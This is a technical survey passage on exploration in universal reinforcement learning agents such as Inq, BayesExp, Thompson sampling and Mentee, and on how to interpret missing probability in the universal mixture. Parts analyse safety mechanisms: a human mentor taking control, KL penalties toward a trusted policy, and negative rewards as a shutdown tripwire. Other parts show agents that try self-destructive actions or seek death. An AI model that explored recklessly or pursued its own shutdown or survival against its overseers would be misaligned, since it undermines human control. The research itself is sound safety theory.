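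KL-KSA gives no value to noise, or to a trap that it knows it could never escape. If it only suspects a trap, it delays the test but still carries it out. Suppose a lever has a 50% chance of permanently breaking the agent's sensors, and pulling it would reveal whether it does, a gain of 1 bit. If the rest of the world offers 10 bits, pulling the lever first has an expected gain of 1 + 10/2 = 6 bits, and pulling it last has an expected gain of 11. An agent that doesn't discount therefore saves the lever for last. An agent that discounts pulls it as soon as the other available gains become small enough.

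### Asymptotic optimality

A reward-seeking agent must eventually stop exploring, or at least explore less and less. The usual standard for such agents compares the expected future discounted reward of the agent's policy after each history with that of the best possible policy from the same position, with both values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment on the list, the gap between these values converges to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all time steps so far converges to zero.

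Suppose one action earns a point with probability 2/3 and another earns a point with probability 1/3. An agent that takes the worse action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one at all other steps, is weakly optimal because its mistakes make up a shrinking share of its steps. It is not strongly optimal, because its value dips by the same amount before each mistake.

AIXI meets neither standard. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a safe action that always pays 1/2 and a risky action that pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the risky action never paying, 1/4 to it paying from step 0, 1/12 from step 1, 1/24 from step 2 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, one try at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent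 should explore. But suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever pay is now 1/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from playing safe, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts paying at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could from then on.

One remedy is to explore more than the expected reward justifies. However, Cohen and colleagues cite a proof from 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Roughly, a deterministic agent that stops exploring may miss a later change in its environment, and one that keeps exploring lowers its value each time it explores. A random policy can avoid this dilemma. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times in its first million steps and infinitely often in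 total, yet its chance of exploring at each step falls toward zero over time.

Even this schedule isn't enough in general. If some feature of the environment is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of explorations at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the agent may well never see it. A better schedule has to depend on what the agent has left to learn.

### Exploring in bursts

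*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) combines a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring policy. It proves bounds on the number of steps at which such an agent falls noticeably short of optimal, and shows that the agent adapts when the environment is easier than the worst case. BayesExp applies this combination to the universal setting and uses expected information gain to switch between the two policies.

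BayesExp's rule uses the effective horizon, which is the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total discounted weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is 44 steps. The designer picks a sequence of thresholds εₜ that falls towards zero. At each decision, BayesExp calculates the largest expected information gain within its effective horizon. If that gain exceeds εₜ, it follows the most informative plan for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one action that maximises expected reward and then decides again.

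BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if the effective horizon at step t, divided by εₜ, grows more slowly than t. This condition comes from counting the steps the agent spends exploring. The expected gains of all its bursts total at most the prior entropy divided by w(μ), which is 6 bits for the always-1 environment in the example with LOOK and FLIP. If every burst so far had an expected gain above 0.01 bits, the expected number of bursts is at most 600. At 44 steps each, they take up at most 26,400 steps, or 2.6% of the first million. As long as this share shrinks to zero, exploration doesn't affect the long-run average. Between bursts, the agent expects to learn little from any plan, so its forecasts are nearly right for every plan and its reward-seeking action is nearly optimal.

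Some discount rules violate the condition. If the reward at step t has a weight of 1/t², the 1% horizon at step t is about 99t steps. An agent that has run for 1,000 steps would have to explore for about 99,000 more in a single burst.

Thompson sampling explores without calculating information gain. Like Ortega and Braun's control rule, it acts on an environment drawn at random from the posterior, but it keeps each one for a whole effective horizon instead of drawing a new one at every step. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero. The agent keeps learning because it tests and refutes overly optimistic environments whenever it draws them, and the true environment never loses all its posterior weight. *On the Foundations of Universal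 Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) discusses the two agents alongside a third, Inq, which is strongly optimal.

### Inq

Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", comes from the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues. For every length m, it considers the most informative expedition, or m-step plan, that could start now, and also those that would have started up to m − 1 steps ago. At each step, it takes the action that a given expedition recommends with probability

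ρ = min( 1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected gain of the expedition )

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the action that maximises expected reward.

The first term in the formula keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. There are at most m expeditions of length m, one for each starting time, so their total probability is at most 1/(m(m+1)). This bound is 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/6 for two-step and 1/12 for three-step, and the bounds for all lengths sum to 1. The second term makes the agent less likely to explore as it runs out of things to learn.

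In the earlier covered-sensor example with the PEEK action available, PEEK has an expected gain of 0.070 bits, so with η = 1 Inq chooses it as a one-step expedition with probability 0.07. LIFT followed by LOOK has an expected gain of 0.704 bits, which is above the cap of 1/12, so Inq starts this expedition with probability 1/12.

Inq makes a new random draw at every step and doesn't commit to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition three times in a row, which has a probability of at most (1/36)³, or about 1 in 47,000. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because commitment would make the agent's value drop sharply each time it started a long expedition. Weak optimality allows such drops if they are rare enough, but strong optimality doesn't.

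### Why Inq becomes optimal

The proof first shows that the true environment keeps some of its weight. It uses 1/w(μ | h), the reciprocal of the posterior weight. Under the true environment, the expected value of this reciprocal after the next percept equals its present value. For example, if the random environment is the true one, its reciprocal weight starts at 4. After LOOK it becomes 5 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 4. By a standard theorem, a nonnegative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The weight therefore can't go to zero, because its reciprocal would then go to infinity.

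Next, exploration has to fade. If Inq chooses an m-step expedition with probability ρ at each of its steps, it carries out the whole expedition with probability at least ρᵐ. The expected information it really gains over those steps is then at least ρᵐ times the expedition's expected gain. Since ρ is at most η times that gain, the result is at least ρᵐ⁺¹/η. The total can't exceed the entropy of the prior, which is finite. Adding up over all starting times, and dividing by w(μ) to pass from the agent's expectation to the true environment, gives

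expected sum of ρᵐ⁺¹ over all steps ≤ m · η · H(w) / w(μ)

A sum of nonnegative terms can be finite only if the terms go to zero, so ρ goes to zero for every length m. The total chance of exploring also goes to zero, because expeditions of 100 steps or more together never have more than a 1% chance, and a higher cutoff gives a correspondingly smaller limit.

The bound is a poor guide to when exploration will fade. In the always-1 environment with η = 1, it allows the best two-step expedition to keep a probability of 0.05 or more for up to 12/0.05³ = 96,000 steps on average, even though a few LOOKs would establish the only fact the environment contains.

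Once ρ is close to zero, the expected information gain of the best expedition is also close to zero, and the inequality used for KL-KSA applies. The mixture's predictions over any fixed number of steps become accurate for every policy, including the optimal one.

Accurate forecasts then lead to good decisions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight on future rewards. When the forecasts for all 44-step plans are nearly right, the plan with the highest expected reward under the mixture is nearly the best plan in the true environment. Inq follows that plan unless it explores, and the chance that it explores in the next 44 steps also goes to zero. The same argument works for longer horizons, which leave as little weight on later rewards as we like, so the gap between Inq's value and the optimum goes to zero.

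The last part of the argument requires a bounded horizon. This means that for each small fraction ε, some fixed number of steps contains all but ε of the weight, however old the agent is. Constant discount factors satisfy this. The forecasts converge for any fixed number of steps, but an agent with a growing horizon needs them to be right over ever more steps. Suppose the forecast error for the next k steps at time t were k/t. For k = 44, the error would vanish as t grew. For an agent with the 1/t² weights and a horizon of 99t steps, it would stay at 99. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq fails when the horizon grows without bound, and tentatively that every agent does.

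The result holds for any countable list of environments and any finite-entropy prior that gives the true environment positive weight. With the full list of computable environments, Inq is not computable, and no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Some version of the weakly optimal BayesExp is limit computable, however. With a finite list, a computer can run Inq exactly. Much simpler exploration rules are enough when the environment keeps returning to the same few states. Cohen and colleagues have in mind environments that don't, such as a conversation, which never returns to exactly the same point.

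Inq learns more than it needs to, and would tend to read the irrelevant serial number in the earlier example. *Exploration Potential* (2016) instead proposes a measure on the scale of rewards, the expected absolute deviation of the values of optimal policies under the agent's beliefs. An agent learns to act optimally if and only if this quantity converges to zero. The proof for Inq gives only one direction of this result for expected information gain, that an agent with nothing left to learn can act optimally. An agent can also act optimally while it still has much to learn.

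### Tests in grid worlds

Researchers tested these agents between 2017 and 2020 in small simulated mazes. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the agent moves around a square grid and sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on it. The tile looks like any empty tile, so the agent has to step on it to find the dispenser.

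In one run on a 10×10 grid, KL-KSA found the dispenser early but ignored it and kept exploring, and by step 440 it had discovered over 90% of the maze. Agents that sought surprise did worse. Under one model, this was because they stayed at the dispenser once they had found it, since its random rewards were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze. In the same situation, KL-KSA had nothing left to learn and wandered at random.

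The result also depended on what the agents were uncertain about. Under that model, the agents knew the layout of the maze and were unsure only where the dispenser was, so they had nothing left to learn once they found it. When the agents also had to learn the layout, KL-KSA's lead over the surprise-seekers was considerably larger.

Cohen and colleagues used the same framework to compare Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling, averaging over 50 runs with a discount factor of 0.99. Each agent planned six steps ahead, using 600 random simulations per decision instead of exact expectimax. The three agents performed about equally well on 10×10 grids, but on 20×20 grids Thompson sampling did worse than the other two, which were again similar. Thompson sampling often drew an environment in which the dispenser was more than six steps away. With no reward within its planning horizon, it moved at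 random, while Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit new tiles.

These tests are very small demonstrations and provide little evidence about the theorems. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next six steps carry only 5.9% of the discounted weight, and covering 99% would take 459 steps. Exploring a grid well also amounts to visiting new tiles, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, so a simple novelty bonus might have worked as well as information gain. In the earlier survey, Thompson sampling usually earned less reward than the plain Bayesian agent, even though only Thompson sampling has an optimality guarantee.

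### Traps

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy available from its current situation. Suppose there are two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0. An agent that goes through the second door gets no reward from then on, but it counts as optimal because no policy could do better. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that destroys itself at the first step also satisfies their definition.

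A stricter measure is regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the beginning. No agent can keep its regret low in every environment, because the doors may be the other way round. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Much reinforcement learning research makes a similar assumption, called ergodicity, that an agent can get from any state to any other.

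Cohen and colleagues argued in 2020 that without this assumption, asymptotic optimality itself is dangerous. They consider an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment and assume "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

From these two premises, Cohen and colleagues derive a lemma they call "Try Everything". If a program can recognise a situation, and the situation comes up infinitely often, then the agent must try each computable way of behaving for m steps in that situation infinitely many times. Suppose it tries one of them only nine times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth attempt, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the tenth attempt, so it has the same experience in both environments. In the second one, it repeatedly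 passes up a value of 1 while its own value stays below that, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the first premise.

Suppose the agent keeps returning to situations in which some sequence of actions would destroy it with a probability of at least 1%. By the lemma, it tries the sequence infinitely often. Its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most 0.004%. With probability 1, therefore, either something destroys the agent or such opportunities eventually stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that no longer has these opportunities "incapacitated", arguing that in the real world almost any useful freedom includes the means of self-destruction.

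A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, but only for situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's life. Dropping the No Heaven assumption does little to avoid these results, because Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything whether or not it holds.

"Incapacitated" seems too strong for some of the cases it covers, because the theorem applies to any event, and destruction also becomes inaccessible if someone fences off the cliff. But a designer can't count on that happening, and the first part of the argument is hard to fault. The premise to give up is that the agent must be optimal in every computable environment. This requirement forces the agent to take seriously the possibility that a tenth jump off the cliff leads to paradise when the first nine led only to injury. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from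 high enough. He never tried, and so accepted a small chance of missing out forever.

AIXI also accepts such chances when it stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable given their result, but stopping leaves the agent dependent on its prior. In an online discussion of their paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked for a guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality that doesn't reduce to maximising expected utility. The reply was that there is no good general answer, because asking for good performance over a realistic distribution of environments leads back to maximising an expectation.

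### Leaving exploration to a mentor

If trying everything is fatal, an agent can let someone else decide what to try. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed a short-sighted agent that uses expected information gain to decide when a human mentor should act in its place. Cohen and colleagues extended the idea to Mentee, an agent that plans further ahead. Mentee needs a more complicated schedule because exploration may take any number of steps.

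Mentee is uncertain about two things, its environment and the mentor's policy, and has a finite-entropy prior over each. It updates its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor acts. At each step, it calculates how much it would expect to learn about both from m steps of mentoring, for every length m, and includes stretches that would have begun a few steps ago. It hands control to the mentor with probability

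Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min( 1, (η/m) · expected gain ), summed over lengths and starting times

Otherwise Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward. The formula is close to Inq's. The main difference is that Inq calculates the gain from the most informative plan, which may be reckless, while Mentee calculates it from what the mentor would probably do.

Cohen and colleagues prove, again assuming a bounded horizon, that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor goes to zero, and that in the long run the value of Mentee's policy is at least as high as the mentor's. The first result follows as it does for Inq. If the probability kept rising back above some fixed level, the mentor would complete enough stretches of control to provide infinite information, but the priors contain only a finite amount.

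For the second result, Mentee's forecasts have to become accurate for only two policies, its own and the mentor's. They become accurate for its own policy because it follows that policy almost all the time, and for the mentor's because there is nothing more to learn from it. If the mentor's policy were better by some fixed margin again and again, Mentee would detect this and change its behaviour. It doesn't need accurate forecasts for actions that neither it nor the mentor takes, such as jumping off the cliff.

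Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but the guarantee does not make Mentee safe overall. When Mentee pursues reward on its own, it may misjudge an unfamiliar action and destroy itself. The comparison with the mentor also starts from Mentee's current position. If Mentee is already in a trap, it satisfies the guarantee easily because the mentor could do no better from there.

The mentor must be trusted not to cause the disaster, but doesn't have to be an expert at earning reward. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. A mentor who can recognise dangerous actions as they come up could veto them instead, which would interfere less with a competent agent. But people often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated or unfamiliar, and they might not recognise the danger if an agent began that sequence.

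Another approach is to train a model to imitate a trusted policy and penalise the agent for departing from the model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that a penalty based on KL divergence keeps very unlikely outcomes very unlikely, then examines how reliable the penalty is when the model is only approximate. Suppose the trusted policy takes a disastrous action once in a million steps and the agent takes it once in a hundred. If these policies choose between only two actions, they differ by 0.12 bits per step, which is enough to matter under a strict penalty. If the model mistakenly gives the disastrous action a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty is zero. Mentee doesn't have this problem when it explores, because the real mentor chooses the action.

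Mentors' time is valuable, so it matters how quickly an agent stops asking for help. Cohen and colleagues calculate the expected information gain from each pull of a slot machine whose chance of paying out is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n pulls, the gain falls in proportion to 1/n. It is 0.28 bits for the first pull and still 0.007 bits after 100 pulls. An agent that asks for help in proportion to such gains will keep asking occasionally for a long time.

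Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on 10×10 grids containing traps that each gave a reward of −30 forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor because it learned to stay near the dispensers. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The mentor's perfect knowledge of the traps made this an easy case, and real mentors will sometimes be wrong about what is safe.

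## Missing probability in the universal mixture

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that an agent's forecasts for the next percept add up to 1. Under the universal prior they add up to less, because the mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts. The probability that an environment ν leaves unassigned after history h and action a is its semimeasure loss:

L(ha) = 1 − Σ ν(e | ha), summed over percepts e

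For example, an environment that assigns probability 0.6 to a 0 and 0.3 to a 1 has a loss of 0.1. The mixture's loss is the average of the environments' losses, using their posterior weights.

Theorists have treated this missing 0.1 as a defect to remove, a real chance that the interaction ends, or ignorance about what comes next. The expected information gain from the same action can differ greatly between these treatments.

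### How much probability goes missing

Along the history that an agent actually experiences, the loss is usually small. Write ξ′ for the mixture's forecast after rescaling it to add up to 1. If the true environment μ has no loss of its own, the mixture's error at each step splits into two parts:

KL(μ, ξ) = KL(μ, ξ′) + log₂(1/(1 − L))

Solomonoff's bound limits the total expected error to K(μ) bits, so it also limits the total of the second part. If μ has a complexity of 20 bits, the expected number of steps at which the mixture's loss exceeds 10% is at most 132 over the infinite future.

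The argument needs a computable source. For other sequences the loss can be almost total, as Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) show for Solomonoff's passive predictor M in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. They choose a number n and build a string one symbol at a time while approximating M from below. Whenever the approximation shows that adding one symbol would give a string with probability above 2⁻ⁿ, they add the other symbol instead. Each addition gives up more than 2⁻ⁿ of probability, so the process must stop, and neither continuation then has probability above 2⁻ⁿ. But a program given n can generate the string, so M gives the string a probability of at least 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. Since K(n) grows only about as fast as log n, the two continuations together get a vanishing share of the string's probability as n increases. By joining such strings, Lattimore and colleagues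 obtain an infinite sequence on which M's loss comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again.

Solomonoff's bound covers only the actions an agent takes. If an environment stops producing percepts after an action the agent has never tried, the history contains no evidence against that environment, so it keeps its weight in the mixture. The missing probability can therefore stay large for untried actions, which are the ones an agent most needs to evaluate when it plans to learn.

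### Rescaling the forecasts

Solomonoff's remedy was to divide each forecast by the sum of the forecasts, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. This method, called Solomonoff normalisation, preserves the ratio between the forecasts at every step.

Normalisation is safe for prediction because it divides by a number no greater than 1, so it never lowers the probability of any string. The normalised mixture therefore still dominates every environment on the list. According to *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, it converges with the same error bound as M.

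The best argument for normalising comes from sequences that are only partly predictable. Suppose that every second symbol repeats the one before it, and the remaining symbols follow no computable rule. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the probability the normalised predictor assigns to each repeated symbol converges to 1. The same holds for any computable rule that predicts some of the symbols and is never wrong. A practical case is learning to label images when no computable distribution generates the images.

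The proof takes every program that would break the pattern and cuts off its output at the first violation, so that each one prints a single finite string. Along any infinite sequence, such programs contribute a vanishing share of M's probability, so the ratio of the wrong symbol's predicted probability to the right symbol's tends to zero.

Without normalisation, M can fail to learn a deterministic pattern. Lattimore and colleagues take their sequence with repeated large losses and double every symbol. M's forecast for the second copy of a symbol does not converge to 1, because M keeps leaving part of the probability unassigned. The forecast for the right symbol still never drops below some positive constant, and choosing the symbol to which M gives the higher probability is eventually always correct. The positive result for the normalised predictor covers only deterministic patterns and doesn't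 establish how quickly it learns them.

Normalising also affects how beliefs respond to evidence. Nicod's criterion is the principle that seeing a black raven should raise one's confidence that all ravens are black. Leike reports that, on a deterministic computable sequence, the unnormalised prior violates this principle infinitely often and the normalised prior only finitely often. This supports normalising only weakly, because Leike also argues that the principle is false in general. Suppose one world has 100 black ravens, another has 1,000 black ravens and one white one, and each has a million other birds. If a bird drawn at random is a black raven, it probably came from the second world, where not all ravens are black.

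The main objection to normalising is that it can be done in more than one way. Suppose two environments have equal weight. The first always returns a 0, and the second returns a 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns nothing. The mixture gives the two percepts probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, which Solomonoff's method rescales to 10/11 and 1/11. If we rescale each environment before averaging, both percepts have a probability of 1/2. Solomonoff's method in effect penalises an environment for failing to predict, while the other method does not. A third option is to remove every program that will eventually stop producing output. Leike and Hutter show that on some reference machines the result is not limit computable, meaning that no program can approximate it even in the limit. Solomonoff's version is limit computable.

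Lattimore and colleagues consider Solomonoff's method the most attractive, both philosophically and technically. Sterkenburg (2026) finds it less attractive. He asks in *Solomonoff Induction* why someone who accepts a predictor that is only limit computable should not instead average over all limit computable probability distributions, which have no missing probability. One answer is that this average would not itself be limit computable, by the same kind of argument that shows M is not computable.

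### Missing probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the mixture's missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step. The agent dies if no percept arrives, because it then has no new history to respond to and never acts again.

Every semimeasure corresponds to an ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences, in which the probability that the sequence ends at a given point is the missing probability at that point. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, the missing probability is equivalent to an explicit death state. This state is a special percept with a reward of 0 that receives the missing probability and repeats forever once it has appeared. Every policy has the same value with the death state as without it.

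*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives, and all rewards from then on count as 0. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 has a chance of only 2⁻ᵗ of receiving its reward at step t, so that policy is worth 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 2/3. The agent therefore chooses action 1, the safer option.

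Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. Adding the same number to every reward ordinarily doesn't change which policy is best. Here, however, always choosing action 1 is worth −2 and always choosing action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent prefers the action that may kill it. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever something worth more than 0 is available. If all rewards are negative, such an agent seeks death. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, making an agent shut itself down once it is able to, but they acknowledge that this agent would pose dangers of its own.

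Survival also distorts the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to an environment that kills it with probability 0.1 at every step and to an otherwise identical safe one. Each step it survives multiplies the ratio of the risky environment's weight to the safe one's by 0.9. After 50 steps the ratio is about 0.005, and the agent is more than 99% sure that it is safe. If the risky environment is the true one, only about one agent in 200 survives that long, and it still faces a 10% risk at the next step. The agent cannot correct its mistake, because only its own death would be evidence of the risk. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along its actual history, even in a risky environment. AIXI can still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

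There are good reasons to doubt that the loss has much to do with death. Lattimore and colleagues make M lose nearly all its probability on sequences of 0s and 1s that have nothing dangerous about them. A robot that crushed its own camera would probably go on receiving blank images, which are percepts like any other. Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's framework is supposed to be general because any prediction problem can be encoded in a binary sequence, so the end of the world could be encoded too if it is a possible outcome. He considers semimeasures mainly a formal necessity. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a chance of death, and Wyeth repeats the criticism in a note on their paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*.

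### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose that when an environment's probabilities add up to 0.9, it simply makes no prediction about the remaining 0.1. The appropriate representation is then a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that an agent considers possible without giving them weights. For a semimeasure ν, Wyeth and Hutter use the set of all distributions p that satisfy

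p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A

They call this set the core of ν. In effect, the core contains every distribution that results from dividing the missing probability among continuations of the history. If ν gives the next symbol a 0.6 probability of being 0 and a 0.3 probability of being 1, the core contains every distribution in which the probability of a 0 is between 0.6 and 0.7.

An agent that has a set of distributions instead of one needs a new way to calculate expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a standard tool in the theory of imprecise probability. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

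C(u) = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, from b = 0 to infinity

This adds up, over all levels b, the probability that the utility is at least b. Suppose a 0 is worth 10 points and a 1 is worth 4. The agent is certain to get at least 4 points, whatever happens to the missing probability, so the levels from 0 to 4 contribute 4 points. Only a 0 is worth more than 4 points, and its guaranteed probability is 0.6, so the levels from 4 to 10 contribute 6 · 0.6 = 3.6 points. The total is 7.6.

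The result is the same as assigning the missing 0.1 to the worst outcome, since 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 4 is also 7.6. In general, the Choquet integral of a bounded utility is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the core gives. An agent that maximises this integral follows a max-min rule, choosing the policy whose worst case is best. With the same numbers, normalisation would give 8 points, and treating the missing probability as a death worth 0 points would give 7.2.

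Interpreting the missing probability as death or as worst-case ignorance nevertheless leads to the same behaviour in the most familiar setting. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards, the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the standard value function for AIXI-type agents. The worst thing that can follow any history is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. An agent that seems to fear death may therefore be expecting the worst whenever its hypotheses make no prediction.

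In the perilous environment, 0 is not a possible reward, and the two interpretations disagree. The worst continuation after the environment stops predicting is now a reward of 1 at every step. For an agent that always chooses action 2, the reward at step t is 2 with probability 2⁻ᵗ and, in the worst case, 1 otherwise. Under the Choquet integral, this policy is worth 4/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 1, so the agent takes the action that the standard agent avoids. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes the values to −5/3 and −2 but doesn't change the agent's preference. The ignorance interpretation thus avoids the strange dependence on the zero point of the reward scale, which seems an advantage. It does so by assuming that no outcome can be worse than the lowest listed reward. If action 2 could destroy the agent, and destruction were worse than a reward of 1, that assumption would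 be a serious mistake.

Wyeth and Hutter's other main result is about computability. If a program can approximate a continuous, nonnegative utility and the semimeasure from below, it can also approximate the Choquet integral from below, because raising the estimated probability of any event can only raise the integral. In contrast, the estimated probability that the interaction ends after a particular history can fall as estimates improve, because it is the probability of the history minus the probabilities of its continuations. An agent that assigns its own utilities to histories that end may therefore have a value function that no program can approximate from below. Being able to approximate the value from below has only a modest practical benefit, since the known approximations to AIXI require only limit computability.

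### An experiment that usually returns nothing

Leike and Hutter use a small example to show how missing probability can mislead an agent that seeks surprise. The example has two environments with equal weights and two actions, α and β.

| Environment | After α | After β |
|---|---|---|
| ν₁ | 0 with probability 0.1, otherwise nothing | 0 with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing |
| ν₂ | 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise nothing | 0 with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing |

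Only α can distinguish the environments. After β, the only possible percept is a 0, and it is equally likely in both.

The mixture gives each percept a probability of 0.05 after α, and gives the 0 a probability of 0.5 after β. The entropy-seeking agent scores an action by −Σ ξ · log₂ ξ. If the forecasts are not normalised, α scores 2 · 0.05 · log₂ 20 = 0.432 and β scores 0.5 · log₂ 2 = 0.5, so the agent chooses β, from which it can learn nothing. Counting "no percept" as a third outcome would increase β's lead, with scores of 0.569 for α and 1 for β, because the agent would then treat the uncertain ending as another source of noise. With normalised forecasts, α scores 1 bit and β scores zero, so the agent correctly chooses α.

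An agent that maximises expected information gain prefers α in most cases, but the size of the gain depends entirely on what the missing probability means.

| Assumption about the missing probability | Expected gain of α (bits) | Expected gain of β (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each environment's forecasts are rescaled to add up to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The interaction really ends, with the same probability in both environments | 0.1 | 0 |
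| Each environment's missing probability may go to either percept | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.311 |

The figure of 1 bit comes from assuming that a percept always arrives and that the missing probability contains no information about the environment. After rescaling, α always returns a 0 in ν₁ and a 1 in ν₂, so the result identifies which of the two is the true environment.

The figure of 0.1 bits comes from assuming that nine times out of ten the interaction ends and the agent learns nothing. Otherwise, the agent learns which environment it is in, a gain of 1 bit. The ending is equally likely in both environments, so it would not be evidence for either even if someone observed it.

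If the chance of an ending differs between environments, the expected information gain also depends on whether the ending counts as evidence. Suppose a third action always ends the interaction in ν₁ and always returns a 0 in ν₂. If we count only what a surviving agent learns, the expected gain is 0.5 bits, since the agent survives half the time and then knows that it is in ν₂. If we add a death percept, as Martin and colleagues do, the gain is 1 bit, because the death percept would identify ν₁. Their proof that the two descriptions are equivalent applies to rewards and does not extend to information gain. If we count only the survivors' gains, gains at successive steps also no longer add up in expectation, unless every environment gives an ending the same probability.

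The range from 0 to 1 bit assumes that a percept always arrives but that the environments don't fully determine its probability. After α, the probability of a 0 is at least 0.1 under ν₁ and at most 0.9 under ν₂. It could therefore be 1/2 under both, which would make the expected gain from α 0 bits, or 1 under ν₁ and 0 under ν₂, which would make it 1 bit. Even β would have an expected gain of 0.311 bits if ν₁ always returned a 0 after it and ν₂ returned each percept half the time.

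The calculation should also use one assumption throughout. Leike and Hutter's definition of expected information gain normalises the mixture's forecasts but not those of the individual environments. In their example, the formula gives −0.232 bits for α and −0.5 bits for β. The ranking is correct, but a negative expected gain makes no sense. It arises because the formula is no longer a divergence between two probability distributions. Rescaling every environment's forecasts before averaging them solves this. However, an environment that gives no probability to any percept can't be rescaled, so the designer would need a separate rule for it.

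### Information gain as a utility

Wyeth and Hutter's agents can have any continuous, nonnegative utility function of the history. Continuity means roughly that events in the distant future make little difference, and it guarantees that an optimal policy exists. To show why continuity is needed, they consider an agent that can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t at step t. Without discounting, it is always better to wait one more step, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter state that their framework includes Orseau's surprise-seeking agents.

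Information gain also fits, at least for an agent with a finite lifetime. The agent's history determines its final posterior weights through Bayes' rule, and therefore the KL divergence of those weights from the prior. This divergence is finite for every history, never negative, and unaffected by anything after the agent's last step.

The framework's benefits don't fully carry over, because its computability result requires a utility that a program can approximate from below. A program approximates a history's surprise, log₂(1/ξ), from above, because the estimate of surprise falls as the estimate of ξ rises. Information gain depends on posterior weights, which are ratios of quantities whose estimates both rise, so its estimates can move in either direction.

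A deeper difficulty is that the Choquet integral treats the missing probability as ignorance about which percept will arrive and takes the worst case, but the weights are still updated as if there were no such ignorance. In Leike and Hutter's example, Bayes' rule with the original probabilities makes either percept after α decisive. The utility is 1 bit whichever one arrives, so the Choquet integral is also 1 bit. Yet if ν₁ makes no prediction about 0.9 of the probability, a 0 does not prove ν₁, because ν₂ might also have returned a 0.

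One could instead take the worst case over both. In the example, α and β would then each have a guaranteed gain of zero, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the useful action. The guaranteed gain of α becomes positive only if each environment returns its percept with a probability above 1/2, and it is 0.531 bits when that probability is 0.9. This worst-case rule discourages an agent from the experiments for which its hypotheses leave the most probability unassigned.

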